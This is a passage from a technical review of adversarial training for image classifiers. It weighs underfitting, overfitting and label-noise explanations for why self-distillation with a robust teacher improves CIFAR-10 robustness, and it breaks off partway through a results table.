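As a remedy, Liu and colleagues also tried raising the attack limit gradually from zero to 8/255. After 200 epochs, a ResNet-18 trained with this warm-up had 46.54% accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD, compared with 45.00% without it. Clean accuracy was about 81.4% in both cases, and repeated runs varied by about 0.2 points or less. Changing only the attack schedule, without any teacher, therefore gained about as much robustness as a second round of training does. This is the best evidence that ordinary adversarial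 training misses solutions it could reach.

This evidence still concerns test images, though, and it comes from the end of a long run, when robust overfitting has usually set in, so part of the gain may be a milder decline in robustness. Bad luck in the loss landscape can't fully explain the underfitting either. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained the same WideResNet-28-10 ten times and got 54.44% robust accuracy, give or take 0.39 points. If each run got stuck wherever it happened to land, the results should have varied much more, so whatever holds the first round back does so in every run.

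### Underfitting by the attacker

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, use "underfitting" for something else again. In their account, what goes unsolved is the inner problem of adversarial training, finding the worst permitted change to each image. They define the shortfall as

$$G = \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x+f(\theta,x,y), y),$$

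where *f* is the attack that the training program actually uses. Each weight update lowers the loss under *f*. It can do so by making the network robust, but also by making *f* miss, and nothing in the procedure corrects for that. Li and colleagues call the result perturbation underfitting.

Li and colleagues' clearest case is a close variant of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against a single-step attack. Its test accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.36% at epoch 20 to 0% at epoch 21. At the same epoch, the single-step attack's perturbations also became no more damaging than random noise to a separately trained robust network. When Li and colleagues let the attack's starting point and step size adapt during training, most of the collapse disappeared.

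There is less evidence for the ten-step attack that most second-round experiments use. Li and colleagues showed that five-step PGD becomes weaker relative to 20-step PGD as training goes on, but the decline is much less severe than the single-step collapse. Their method, which strengthens the attack throughout training and also perturbs the network's inner layers, reached 49.30% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.43% for ten-step PGD training.

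Perturbation underfitting could explain a second-round gain only if having a teacher led to stronger attacks. RSLAD uses a different attack, and Zi and colleagues traced part of its advantage over ARD to that change. But ARD uses the usual attack, and its students also became more robust than teachers with the same architecture, so stronger attacks are at most part of the explanation.

### Whether soft labels are easier to fit

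If the loss landscape is the obstacle, the teacher must make it smoother. Its soft labels probably do this by reducing the gap the network needs between class scores. To output 99% cat and 1% dog, a network must score cat 4.6 higher than dog, and under a hard label the loss keeps falling as that gap grows. The network also has to maintain the gap under every permitted change to the image. If the teacher's label is 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. A network with smaller gaps can respond less steeply to its input, which should shrink the jumps in the gradient.

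A teacher with the student's own architecture has a further advantage, because the student can certainly reproduce its predictions. If the student had exactly the teacher's weights, the clean-image term of the RSLAD loss would be zero, leaving only the attacked-image term, which measures how far an attack moves the teacher's own predictions. A student with a lower loss must, on average, keep its predictions under attack closer to the teacher's clean predictions than the teacher does. With hard labels, there may be no ResNet-18 that comes close to satisfying them all.

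This explanation is inferred rather than measured. A direct test would train the same network with hard labels and with a teacher's labels, then compare the gradients, the sharpness of the final minimum and the loss on attacked training images. Liu and colleagues varied the attack limit but kept the hard labels, so their results don't show whether the explanation is right.

In a cruder test, Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with RSLAD on three kinds of soft label and compared the students' robust accuracy on test images under AutoAttack. Label smoothing, in the first row, takes a fixed share of probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others.

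| Source of the soft labels | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Teacher with ordinary training | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Teacher with adversarial training | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Soft labels alone are clearly not enough, since the smoothed labels produced a less robust network than TRADES does with no teacher. A defender of the landscape explanation can fairly reply that smoothing relaxes every target by the same amount, whereas a robust teacher relaxes the targets most for the images that are hardest for it. But the student trained on smoothed labels also lost four points between its best and last checkpoints, which looks like overfitting rather than underfitting.

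### What a small network reaches with more images

Robustness can improve much more than it does in a second round of training, without any change to the architecture. Gowal and colleagues sampled new images from a published diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradually removing noise. That model had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They labelled the new images with an ordinary classifier that was 95.68% accurate on test images, then used TRADES to train robust networks on both the generated and the original images.

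Without generated images, their ResNet-18 reached 50.64% accuracy on test images under AutoAttack combined with one further attack. With 100 million generated images, it reached 58.50%. This gain of almost eight points is about six times what a second round of training added in Zi and colleagues' experiment. The ResNet-18 trained with generated images also beat a WideResNet-70-16 trained on the original images alone, which reached 57.14% with more than twenty times as many parameters.

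Other groups have found the same pattern. The table shows results for ResNet-18 and its close variant PreActResNet-18 from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. It includes the two best entries that used only the original images and every entry that added generated images.

| Generated images | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.24% | 51.06% |
| None | 85.71% | 52.48% |
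| 10 million | 84.59% | 55.54% |
| 1 million | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| 1 million | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| 100 million (Gowal and colleagues) | 87.35% | 58.63% |

The training methods differ between rows, which is presumably why 10 million images did worse than 1 million. Even so, every network trained with generated images scores at least three points higher than every network trained without them.

Even 58.6% is probably not the limit for a network of this size, because image generators have improved since 2021. The leaderboard has no ResNet-18 trained on the newer images, but it does have results for the larger WideResNet-28-10. That network reached 63.38% with Gowal and colleagues' 100 million images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a better diffusion model, and the leaderboard lists their WideResNet-28-10 at 67.31% with only 20 million images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for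 Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised that to 67.86% by also training the classifier on the diffusion model's internal representations. Image quality clearly matters, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also cites evidence that poor images limit what a larger training set can add.

If underfitting only means that a better setting of the weights exists, this is the strongest evidence for it. ResNet-18 can be at least six points more robust than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 makes it. But the cause seems to be a shortage of training images. Gowal and colleagues kept the same kind of loss and attack, so a rugged loss landscape should have stayed rugged.

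The length of training did change, from 400 epochs to 2,000, which complicates the comparison. The longer training probably doesn't explain the gain, since long training on the original images tends to reduce robustness. An epoch here means 50,000 images, so 2,000 epochs come to 100 million, and the network trained on each generated image about once, with almost no opportunity to memorise it.

Even very poor images improved robustness. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million images, which were just coloured blurs. Adding these to the training data of a WideResNet-28-10 raised its robust accuracy by 0.93 points at the best of several mixing ratios. That is nearly as much as a second round of training gained on ResNet-18, and it is difficult to see how blurs could have made the original images easier to fit.

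To find out when capacity matters, Gowal and colleagues used images from another generator, BigGAN, in place of real ones. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and blurs, then tested them on unseen BigGAN images. When the training images came from the same distribution as the test images, networks of every size made almost no errors under attack. When 99% of the training images were blurs, ResNet-18 scored 17 points lower than the larger WideResNet-70-16, even though the remaining 1% covered all ten classes. So a small network can do nearly as well as a large one if its training images are good enough. The gap would be wider with real images, however, because BigGAN's images are less varied than photographs and easier to classify robustly.

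Results on ImageNet were different. Under a perturbation limit of 4/255, adding five million generated images raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy only from 42.57% to 42.75%. For the larger ResNet-152, training on the original images for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised robust accuracy from 40.04% to 44.44%. Networks that gain little from more images but a lot from more training or capacity look underfit in the textbook sense. The evidence suggests the opposite on CIFAR-10, where nearly all the second-round experiments took place.

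The word "shortage" could mislead here, because the diffusion model learned only from the original 50,000 images. Those images, together with any assumptions built into the generator's design, were enough to produce the better ResNet-18. The first round lacked a way to get that much out of them. A second round also gets more out of the same images, using a teacher instead of a generator.

### Networks that fit CIFAR-10 and still fail

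*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) challenges the underfitting view, beginning with an artificial problem. Each input has many large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large coordinates. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate to reach 100% accuracy. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to rely on the arbitrary function, and it can learn the function's value for a combination of large coordinates only if that combination appears in training. If there are at least 64 times as many combinations as training examples, the classifier can do no better than chance on nearly all of them, and its robust accuracy stays below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but more capacity or a better optimiser would not help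 training find it.

CIFAR-10 has some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly from what remained. Such faint information helps classify clean images, but a small perturbation can erase it.

Prach and Lampert then tested whether robust networks lack the capacity to fit the training set, using 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can never move further than their inputs do. If the leading class is far enough ahead, this property proves that no permitted change to the input can alter the answer, so robustness can be measured without an attack. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, these networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with provable robustness, but did much worse on test images. In separate experiments,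 doubling the number of training images added about five points of provable robust accuracy on test images for the same total computation, much more than extra computation on the same images added. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck.

This is a serious problem for the textbook reading because it shows that even an almost perfect robust fit to CIFAR-10 need not carry over to new images. It does not show that ResNet-18 can achieve such a fit under the usual attack. Prach and Lampert did not use adversarial training, and they limited changes by Euclidean length, normally to 36/255. The usual attack can change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, which allows a Euclidean length of about 443/255, twelve times their normal limit. Their simplest network fitted the training set almost perfectly even with a limit of 255/255, but that is little more than half the length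 the usual attack allows.

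## The view that the second round works by preventing overfitting

Prach and Lampert's networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but did much worse on new images, which suggests overfitting rather than underfitting. On this view, the first round of adversarial training fits its training images too closely, and the teacher's soft labels help by keeping the second round from doing the same. Rice and colleagues had already shown that such overfitting greatly reduces robustness, so the only further claim is that a teacher prevents it.

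If the first round underfit in the textbook sense, the second round should lower *L*, the loss on attacked training images with their hard labels. If the teacher works by preventing overfitting, the second round should raise *L*.

### What adversarial training memorises

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of how much a robust network can memorise. The researchers replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random class and trained a WideResNet-28-10 against ten-step PGD. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network could fit them only by memorising the label of each image, and it also had to keep predicting that label under every change PGD could find. When trained with TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images.

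Standard adversarial training failed to converge on the same random labels. Capacity can't be the reason, since TRADES succeeded with the same architecture. Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients, much as Liu and colleagues did. TRADES avoids this problem by fitting the clean images first. Standard training also converged when Dong, Xu and colleagues started it on clean images and gradually shifted the weight to attacked ones.

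With the true labels, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images when trained without regularization such as data augmentation or weight decay. So the loss landscape may be rugged, but it did not keep the first round from fitting its training set. This counts against the textbook version of underfitting. However, the network was much larger than a ResNet-18, and a small network has more difficulty fitting the whole training set.

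Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that robust overfitting comes from memorising hard labels. Some images lie so close to a class boundary that a permitted change leaves them ambiguous, but training on a hard label still pushes the network towards full confidence. The network fits the easier images first and memorises the difficult ones after the learning rate drops, when robust accuracy on test images starts to fall.

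They offer two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the attack limit was small, and a smaller limit leaves fewer images ambiguous. Second, they trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, which means that they put more than nine in ten pairs of images in the same order. Difficulty therefore seems to depend on the images rather than on the particular training run. If so, a first network's uncertainty about an image is a good guide to what a second network would have to memorise, and a soft label that includes this uncertainty removes the need to memorise it.

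*Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), among others, makes the further claim that the hard labels are wrong for these images. Restraining the model can help even when it adds no information. In *NoiLIn* (2021), flipping some of the labels at random during adversarial training reduced robust overfitting, although a randomly flipped label gives no useful information about its image.

### A robust teacher combined with averaged weights

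*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the early methods that improved on early stopping. The method makes two changes to adversarial training, one to smooth the network's outputs and one to smooth its weights.

To smooth the outputs, they first trained two teachers with the student's architecture: a robust teacher, trained adversarially, and an ordinary one, trained on clean images. AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the student's loss as a weighted sum of three terms: the usual loss on attacked images with hard labels, and two distillation losses, one from each teacher. To smooth the weights, they used stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights the network passes through late in training and uses the averaged network to make predictions.

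Chen and colleagues tested the combination on five datasets, with two ways of limiting the attacker and three methods of adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by 0.22 to 2.03 points, and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points. These gains come from the whole combination, and second-round training is only one part of it.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, ran the robust teacher on its own as well as the full package. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and measured accuracy on test images:

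| Training | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% | 84.91% |
| With robust teacher | 48.76% | 46.33% | 82.89% | 85.49% |
| With robust teacher, tuned | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% | 84.47% |
| With both teachers and weight averaging | 49.98% | 49.89% | 85.06% | 85.52% |

The robust teacher alone added 1.41 points at the best checkpoint and 4.91 at the last. So it mostly prevented the late decline, as the overfitting view predicts. The ordinary teacher and weight averaging together added another 1.22 and 3.56 points. They also produced nearly all the improvement in clean accuracy at the best checkpoint. The experiment doesn't show how much each of those two contributed.

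The second row uses Chen and colleagues' settings, a temperature of 2 and equal weight on the teacher's prediction and the hard label. For the third row, Dong, Liu and Shang chose both settings on held-out images and got a temperature of 1.47 and a weight of 0.8 on the teacher. With these settings, the decline after the peak shrank to 0.25 points without averaging model weights. A second round can therefore remove almost all robust overfitting by itself if the soft labels are well chosen.

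In two other experiments, almost all the benefit appeared at the last checkpoint. When Dong, Liu and Shang trained with TRADES, a robust teacher at the standard settings added 0.24 points under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 1.99 at the last. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Chen and colleagues' full method raised robust accuracy from 47.83% to 47.88% at the best checkpoint and from 39.77% to 46.46% at the last. Anyone who had stopped the first round early would have gained almost nothing from the second. But tuning the settings raised the best checkpoint's accuracy on SVHN to 50.58%, so the settings matter here too.

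The gains at the best checkpoint are harder to explain on this view, because robust accuracy has not yet begun to fall there. Defenders of the view can reply that memorisation is already doing harm at the peak, which usually comes just after the learning rate drops. They can say that smaller steps are still improving the network at that point while memorisation is starting to undo the improvement, so a teacher that slows memorisation would let the improvement go further. This is plausible, but it's a guess about the timing that comparing final accuracies can't confirm.

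Whether a network overfits also depends on its size. Dong, Liu and Shang trained versions of one WideResNet with different widths for 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. A medium-sized network's error on attacked test images fell and then rose. A larger network's error fell, rose and eventually fell again. A small network's error fell throughout, so a small enough network has no late decline in robustness for a teacher to prevent.

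### Whether smoothing only hides the gradients

A defence with smoother outputs may score well only because its gradients no longer guide the attacker, even though damaging changes to the image still exist. This is called gradient masking. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues used transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the altered images on a different network and then tries them on the defended one. These attacks don't use the defended network's gradients, so masking them gives no protection.

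Tests with attacks that use no gradients support their conclusion. Under Square Attack, Dong, Liu and Shang measured 53.47% accuracy without a teacher and 54.39% with one at the best checkpoint, and 48.90% and 52.92% at the last. Under RayS, which uses only the network's predicted class, the teacher added 0.83 points at the best checkpoint and 3.87 at the last. These gains are only slightly smaller than those under AutoAttack, so very little of the improvement can be illusory.

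### Why a network's own predictions act as a restraint

It may seem odd that a network could learn anything from the predictions of a copy of itself, which had the same images and labels. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out the answer for kernel regression, a simpler kind of learning that very wide neural networks resemble. Kernel regression looks for a function *f* that comes close to the labels *y* at *K* training points without being too irregular:

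$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (f(x_k)-y_k)^2 + c\,R(f).$$

*R* is a penalty on irregular functions, and *c* sets how much it counts. Write **f** and **y** for the lists of predictions and labels at the training points, and *G* for the matrix of similarities between those points, divided by *K*. Many functions pass through the same values **f**, and the least irregular of them has a penalty of **f**ᵀ*G*⁻¹**f**/*K*. The problem therefore reduces to

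$$\min_{\mathbf{f}} \; \|\mathbf{f}-\mathbf{y}\|^2 + c\,\mathbf{f}^{\top}G^{-1}\mathbf{f}.$$

The eigenvectors of *G* are patterns across the training set, and they turn this into a separate problem for each pattern. Let *d* be a pattern's eigenvalue, and let *f_d* and *y_d* be the amounts of the pattern in the predictions and the labels. Each problem is then to minimise (*f_d* − *y_d*)² + (*c*/*d*)*f_d*². Setting the derivative to zero gives

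$$f_d = \frac{d}{c+d}\,y_d.$$

Training keeps nearly all of a pattern with a large eigenvalue, which a smooth function can express cheaply. It keeps little of a pattern with a small eigenvalue, such as one that separates two very similar images. A second round uses the first round's predictions as its labels, so it multiplies each pattern by the same kind of factor again. If *c* stays the same, then *n* rounds, counting the first training, leave a share of (*d*/(*c* + *d*))ⁿ. For three patterns and *c* = 0.5, the shares are:

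| Eigenvalue *d* | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.907 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |

The second round shrinks the strongest pattern by about 5% and the weakest by about 83%, relative to their size after the first round. If the weak patterns are mostly quirks of the training set, this is a worthwhile tradeoff. By the tenth round, little remains except the strongest pattern, which has itself shrunk by almost 40%. The function now underfits in the textbook sense, because it can no longer fit even the regularities in its training data.

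A single round with a heavier penalty is less selective than two rounds with a lighter one. Raising *c* to 3.5 would cut the weakest pattern to 0.028 in one round, the same as two rounds at 0.5, but it would also cut the strongest to 0.741 instead of 0.907. Mobahi and colleagues make the same point about early stopping, which they treat as accepting a larger training error.

Holding *c* fixed simplifies the analysis by Mobahi and colleagues, in which the trainer sets the permitted training error and *c* takes the value that just meets it. The labels shrink with each round, so the same permitted error becomes larger relative to them, and *c* tends to rise. Eventually a function that is zero everywhere meets the permitted error, and the solution collapses. When Mobahi and colleagues fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after the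 fourth round.

At the opposite extreme, a first round with no training error would reproduce its labels exactly, so the second round would have nothing new to learn from. This helps explain why Lee and Chung found that the overfitted last checkpoint was a worse teacher than the best one.

### From kernels to attacked networks

Mobahi and colleagues also tested the prediction on real networks, though without an attacker. They trained ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for more than ten rounds, training each new network on the previous one's predictions, and repeated every sequence ten times. Accuracy on the training images, measured against the original labels, fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose at first and then fell. Training with the cross-entropy loss, which the theory doesn't cover, gave the same pattern. They also trained new networks and stopped when their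 training loss matched that of the distilled networks. The test accuracies differed, so early stopping was not a substitute for distillation here either.

Adversarial training departs from the theory in a more serious way. In kernel regression, one fixed matrix *G* describes the inputs in every round, but in adversarial training the attacker changes the inputs whenever the weights change. The derivation does not show that the patterns a second round suppresses are the ones an attacker exploits.

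Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues supply part of the missing theory by proving that, in linear regression and linear classification, a penalty on large weights can reduce the error under attack even when the labels contain no noise. Stopping short of a perfect fit can therefore improve robustness for reasons other than avoiding mistakes in the data. Their proof covers an explicit penalty in a single round of training, so the link to distillation still depends on Mobahi and colleagues' result.

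A direct test would continue the original experiment. A third ResNet-18 would start from random weights and learn from the second's predictions under attack, and a fourth would learn from the third. If the kernel theory applies here, robust accuracy on test images should peak after a few rounds and then fall, while accuracy on attacked training images falls throughout. Robust networks are less confident than ordinary ones, so the peak might come early.

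Two recent methods update the teacher but don't run this test. *CARD* (2026) trains a student under a teacher, refines the teacher, and then resumes training the same student under the refined teacher. Because the student keeps its weights, any gain could come from the better teacher or from more training. *CIARD* (2025) keeps the robust teacher fixed for the first 50 of 300 "rounds", apparently epochs of a single run, and then trains it alongside the student so that it adapts to the new attacks.

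*Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) notes that students in ordinary training often improve with each round of distillation, and attributes this to the teachers' predictions becoming less certain and more varied. That is compatible with the later decline, because most earlier experiments stopped after one or two rounds. Repetition may also be a poor use of computing time, since in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), averaging the predictions of three successive ResNet-18 networks gave worse results than averaging networks trained independently.

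### Teachers made during a single run

If the teacher's job is only to restrain the student, it may not have to be a finished network. One alternative is to average the weights during the first round. After each training step, the program updates a second set of weights θ′:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

*Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) was an early use of weight averaging against robust overfitting. Averaging improves robustness but does not stop it from declining later in training. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), the averaged network also became less robust after the learning rate dropped. The short span of the average helps to explain this. With τ = 0.999 and batches of 128 images, most of the average comes from the last two or three epochs, so it overfits once the recent weights do. When Dong, Liu and Shang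 used that τ in Chen and colleagues' package, the drop in robustness from the best checkpoint to the last grew from 0.09 to 0.96 points, even with both teachers.

Averaging the predictions works better. Dong, Xu and colleagues added temporal ensembling to adversarial training. For each training image, the program stores a probability for every class and updates it once per epoch, keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the network's current prediction on the clean image. The loss keeps its hard-label term and adds a penalty on the squared distance between the prediction on the attacked image and the stored average. This penalty starts small and grows, so the network can fit the hard labels of easy images early on, while the less confident stored averages for difficult images later keep it from becoming overconfident on them.

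They compared this with other remedies on ResNet-18, training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Self-adaptive training, in the third row, gradually replaces the hard labels with the network's own running predictions. Accuracy is on test images:

| Training | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Clean, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 47.74% | 41.84% | 83.75% |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 82.68% |
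| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% | 82.81% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 82.35% |
| Chen and colleagues' package | 50.42% | 49.83% | 84.84% |

Label smoothing gained 1.28 points at the best checkpoint, nearly as much as a robust teacher did in Dong, Liu and Shang's similar experiment, but then lost 4.63 points by the end of training. Softening every label equally seems to raise the peak without doing much to stop memorisation, whereas the methods that soften each label according to the image raise the peak and also limit memorisation.

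Temporal ensembling practically equals Chen and colleagues' package under AutoAttack, with a single training run instead of three, including the two teachers. The extra runs add 2.5 points of clean accuracy, probably largely because of the ordinary teacher. On SVHN, temporal ensembling raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.61% to 51.44% at the best checkpoint and from 38.24% to 50.61% at the last, again with no separate teacher.

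*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) combines the two kinds of averaging. Its teacher is a running average of the student's own weights, and the student trains on the teacher's predictions mixed with the hard labels. This method also needs no network trained in advance.

These single-run methods are good evidence for the overfitting view, because their targets come from a network that is still learning. An average over several epochs may be somewhat more accurate than the network at any one of them, so the targets could still contain some new information. But these methods gain two or three points without a finished first model, which is more than second-round training added in Zi and colleagues' original experiment.

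## The view that the teacher corrects wrong labels

Dong, Liu and Shang argue that many of the hard labels in adversarial training are wrong, because they belong to the clean images and an attack changes what an image resembles. A first-round model can supply better labels, so on this view a second round adds robustness for the same reason that correcting a badly labelled dataset improves an ordinary classifier. This is a stronger claim than saying that the teacher's soft labels help only by restraining the student, in which case it would hardly matter whether they were right.

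### The argument for label noise

Some images are ambiguous, so the argument gives each image *x* a true label distribution, *P(Y|x)*, instead of a single true class. One way to picture it is as the share of careful annotators who would choose each class. A blurry photograph might be 80% cat and 20% dog. The argument then has four steps:

1. The labels of the clean images are right, in the sense that they follow this distribution.
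2. An attack makes an image resemble other classes more, so the attacked image *x′* has a different distribution, *P(Y′|x′)*.
3. Adversarial training copies the clean image's label to the attacked image.
4. If the assigned labels follow one distribution and the true labels another, some of the assigned labels must be wrong. Apart from sampling error, their share is at least the average distance between the two distributions.

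The distance here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If an attack changes the probabilities from 80% cat and 20% dog to 70% cat and 30% dog, the distance is 0.1.

Dong, Liu and Shang illustrate the last step with 1,000 copies of one unmistakable cat image. Suppose the attack shifts each copy to 90% cat, with the other 10% spread evenly over the nine remaining classes. If annotators relabelled the attacked copies, they would call about 900 cats and about 100 something else. All 1,000 keep the label "cat" in the training set, so about 100 labels are wrong. An attack that did this to every CIFAR-10 training image would create about 5,000 wrong labels, even though no single image had changed much. These labels are wrong in a statistical sense. "Cat" is still the best single answer for every copy, and the harm comes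 from training the network to be certain of it.

They also prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, *p*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p \geq \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here ε is the attack limit, *N* is the number of images, and *q*, called data quality, is the average true probability of the assigned class on clean images. *L* limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are the probability's smallest and largest curvature near the image. The last term covers sampling error and is about 0.006 for 50,000 images and δ = 0.05. Label noise grows with the size of the attack and the ambiguity of the clean images, and the formula subtracts a correction for curvature.

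The proof assumes an attacker who knows the true probabilities and takes one step in the direction that lowers the probability of the assigned class fastest. An ambiguous image lies some distance from the nearest image that certainly belongs to its class. The probability is at its maximum at that nearest image, so its slope there is zero. It curves downward from there, so it must have a slope at the ambiguous image, and the attacker's step lowers it.

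These assumptions are demanding. If the image can change in even one direction without affecting its class, σ_m is zero and the bound is negative, which makes it useless. The bound is also negative if the clean images are unambiguous, because then *q* = 1. The thousand cats are unambiguous, so the example assumes the shift that the theorem is meant to prove.

A real attacker uses a network's predictions instead of the true probabilities. To cover this case, Dong, Liu and Shang argue that an adversarially trained network approximates the true distribution, and they subtract an allowance for its errors from their bound. But this allowance is too large for the bound to work. If the network's predictions can change by at most *L*_θ per unit of distance, an attack of size ε shifts them by at most *L*_θε. With ten classes, the allowance is at least 2.8*L*_θε, so the bound can never be positive.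 The evidence for label noise in real training is therefore experimental.

In the most direct of these, they attacked a random 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using an adversarially trained network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a WideResNet-28-5 on the altered images without attacking them again. With an attack limit of 16/255, the network overfitted markedly. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise at a radius of 80/255, which they chose to make the test error comparable. So overfitting doesn't require an attack that keeps changing during training, and damaging the images is not enough to cause it. Li, Yu and colleagues likewise report in *Soften to Defend* that very strong Gaussian or random-pixel noise caused no overfitting.

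This is good evidence that fitting attacked images with copied labels is harmful, but weaker evidence that the labels are wrong. An attack removes the cues a network would use to recognise the class, so the network may have to memorise the label even if every annotator would still agree with it. The limit of 16/255 is also twice the usual 8/255, at which people barely notice the change and a cat probably still looks like a cat to nearly everyone.

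### How a first-round model can supply better labels

A soft label doesn't have to be very accurate to be closer to the truth than a hard one. Suppose the true probabilities for an attacked image are 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% frog. The hard label "cat" is at a distance of 0.3 from these. If a teacher also ranks cat first, its temperature can be adjusted until it gives cat exactly 70%. Even if it then gives dog 5% and frog 25%, the distance is only 0.15. If it put the remaining 30% on a class with no true probability, the distance would be 0.3, the same as for the hard label. Dong, Liu and Shang prove more generally that when the teacher ranks the right class first, some temperature makes its label at least as close to the truth as the hard label is.

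If the teacher ranks the wrong class first, mixing in the hard label can correct the order, but changing the temperature can't because it never affects the order. For example, if the teacher assigns a cat image 60% dog and 40% cat, a label with 80% weight on the teacher's output and 20% on the hard label is 52% cat and 48% dog.

Dong, Liu and Shang choose the temperature and the weight by attacking held-out validation images and finding the settings that give the correct labels the highest average log-probability. This score rewards calibration, meaning that a class given 70% should be correct 70% of the time. The hard label cannot be used in the mixture for a validation image, because it is the answer the mixture should predict, and using it alone would always score best. They replace it with the prediction of a network that has overfitted the training set, typically the last checkpoint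 of a long run of adversarial training.

The attacked validation images have only the labels copied from their clean versions. The search therefore matches the teacher's confidence to its chance of agreeing with the copied label, which may not reflect the attacked image's true label distribution. If the search works, calibrated labels are useful, but they could be useful even if attacks never changed an image's true class.

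In the previous section's CIFAR-10 figures, a robust teacher with tuned settings gave PreActResNet-18 a higher peak robust accuracy than one with fixed settings, with almost no decline afterwards. The pattern is the same on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (which has 200 classes), and for two other architectures on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and then at the last. The teacher and student share an architecture.

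| Network and dataset | Hard labels | Teacher, fixed settings | Teacher, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.79%, 19.75% | 25.77%, 23.58% | 26.36%, 26.24% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20%, 15.40% | 17.86%, 17.18% | 18.29%, 18.39% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 42.21%, 39.12% | 43.59%, 42.69% | 44.27%, 44.24% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.29%, 46.04% | 53.11%, 50.97% | 54.17%, 53.71% |

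Tuning the labels added between 1.1 and 2.1 points at the best checkpoint, and the decline afterwards was always below half a point. One pair of settings per dataset was enough for this, although the ideal settings must vary between images. To measure this variation, Dong, Liu and Shang built a dataset with known label distributions by blending each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class and keeping the first image's label. For most images that the network classified correctly, the best temperature lay between 0.5 and 1.5, which is quite a wide range. They acknowledge that their method can't correct labels image by image.

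Results with TRADES only partly fit the theory. Tuned labels added only 0.25 points at the best checkpoint, from 48.50% to 48.75%, and 2.86 at the last. The theory predicts a small gain, because TRADES uses the hard label only for the clean image, where the label is supposed to be right. But Zi and colleagues' original student gained 1.25 points over a TRADES network, and wrong hard labels on attacked images can't explain that gain directly. A defender of the theory could reply that TRADES still trains the prediction on the attacked image to match the one on the clean image, so it copies the clean image's distribution instead of its label. If attacks change what images resemble, the correct distributions for the two images would differ.

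### Whether the teacher should see the attacked image

If attacks change the true distribution, the student should learn the distribution of the attacked image, and the teacher should look at that image to estimate it. Dong, Liu and Shang do this. RSLAD uses the teacher's prediction on the clean image instead, and Zi and colleagues tested what happens when the attacked image replaces it. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher and varied the source of the teacher's prediction in each of the three places where RSLAD uses it:

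| Target for the clean image | Target for the attacked image | Target used to build the attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
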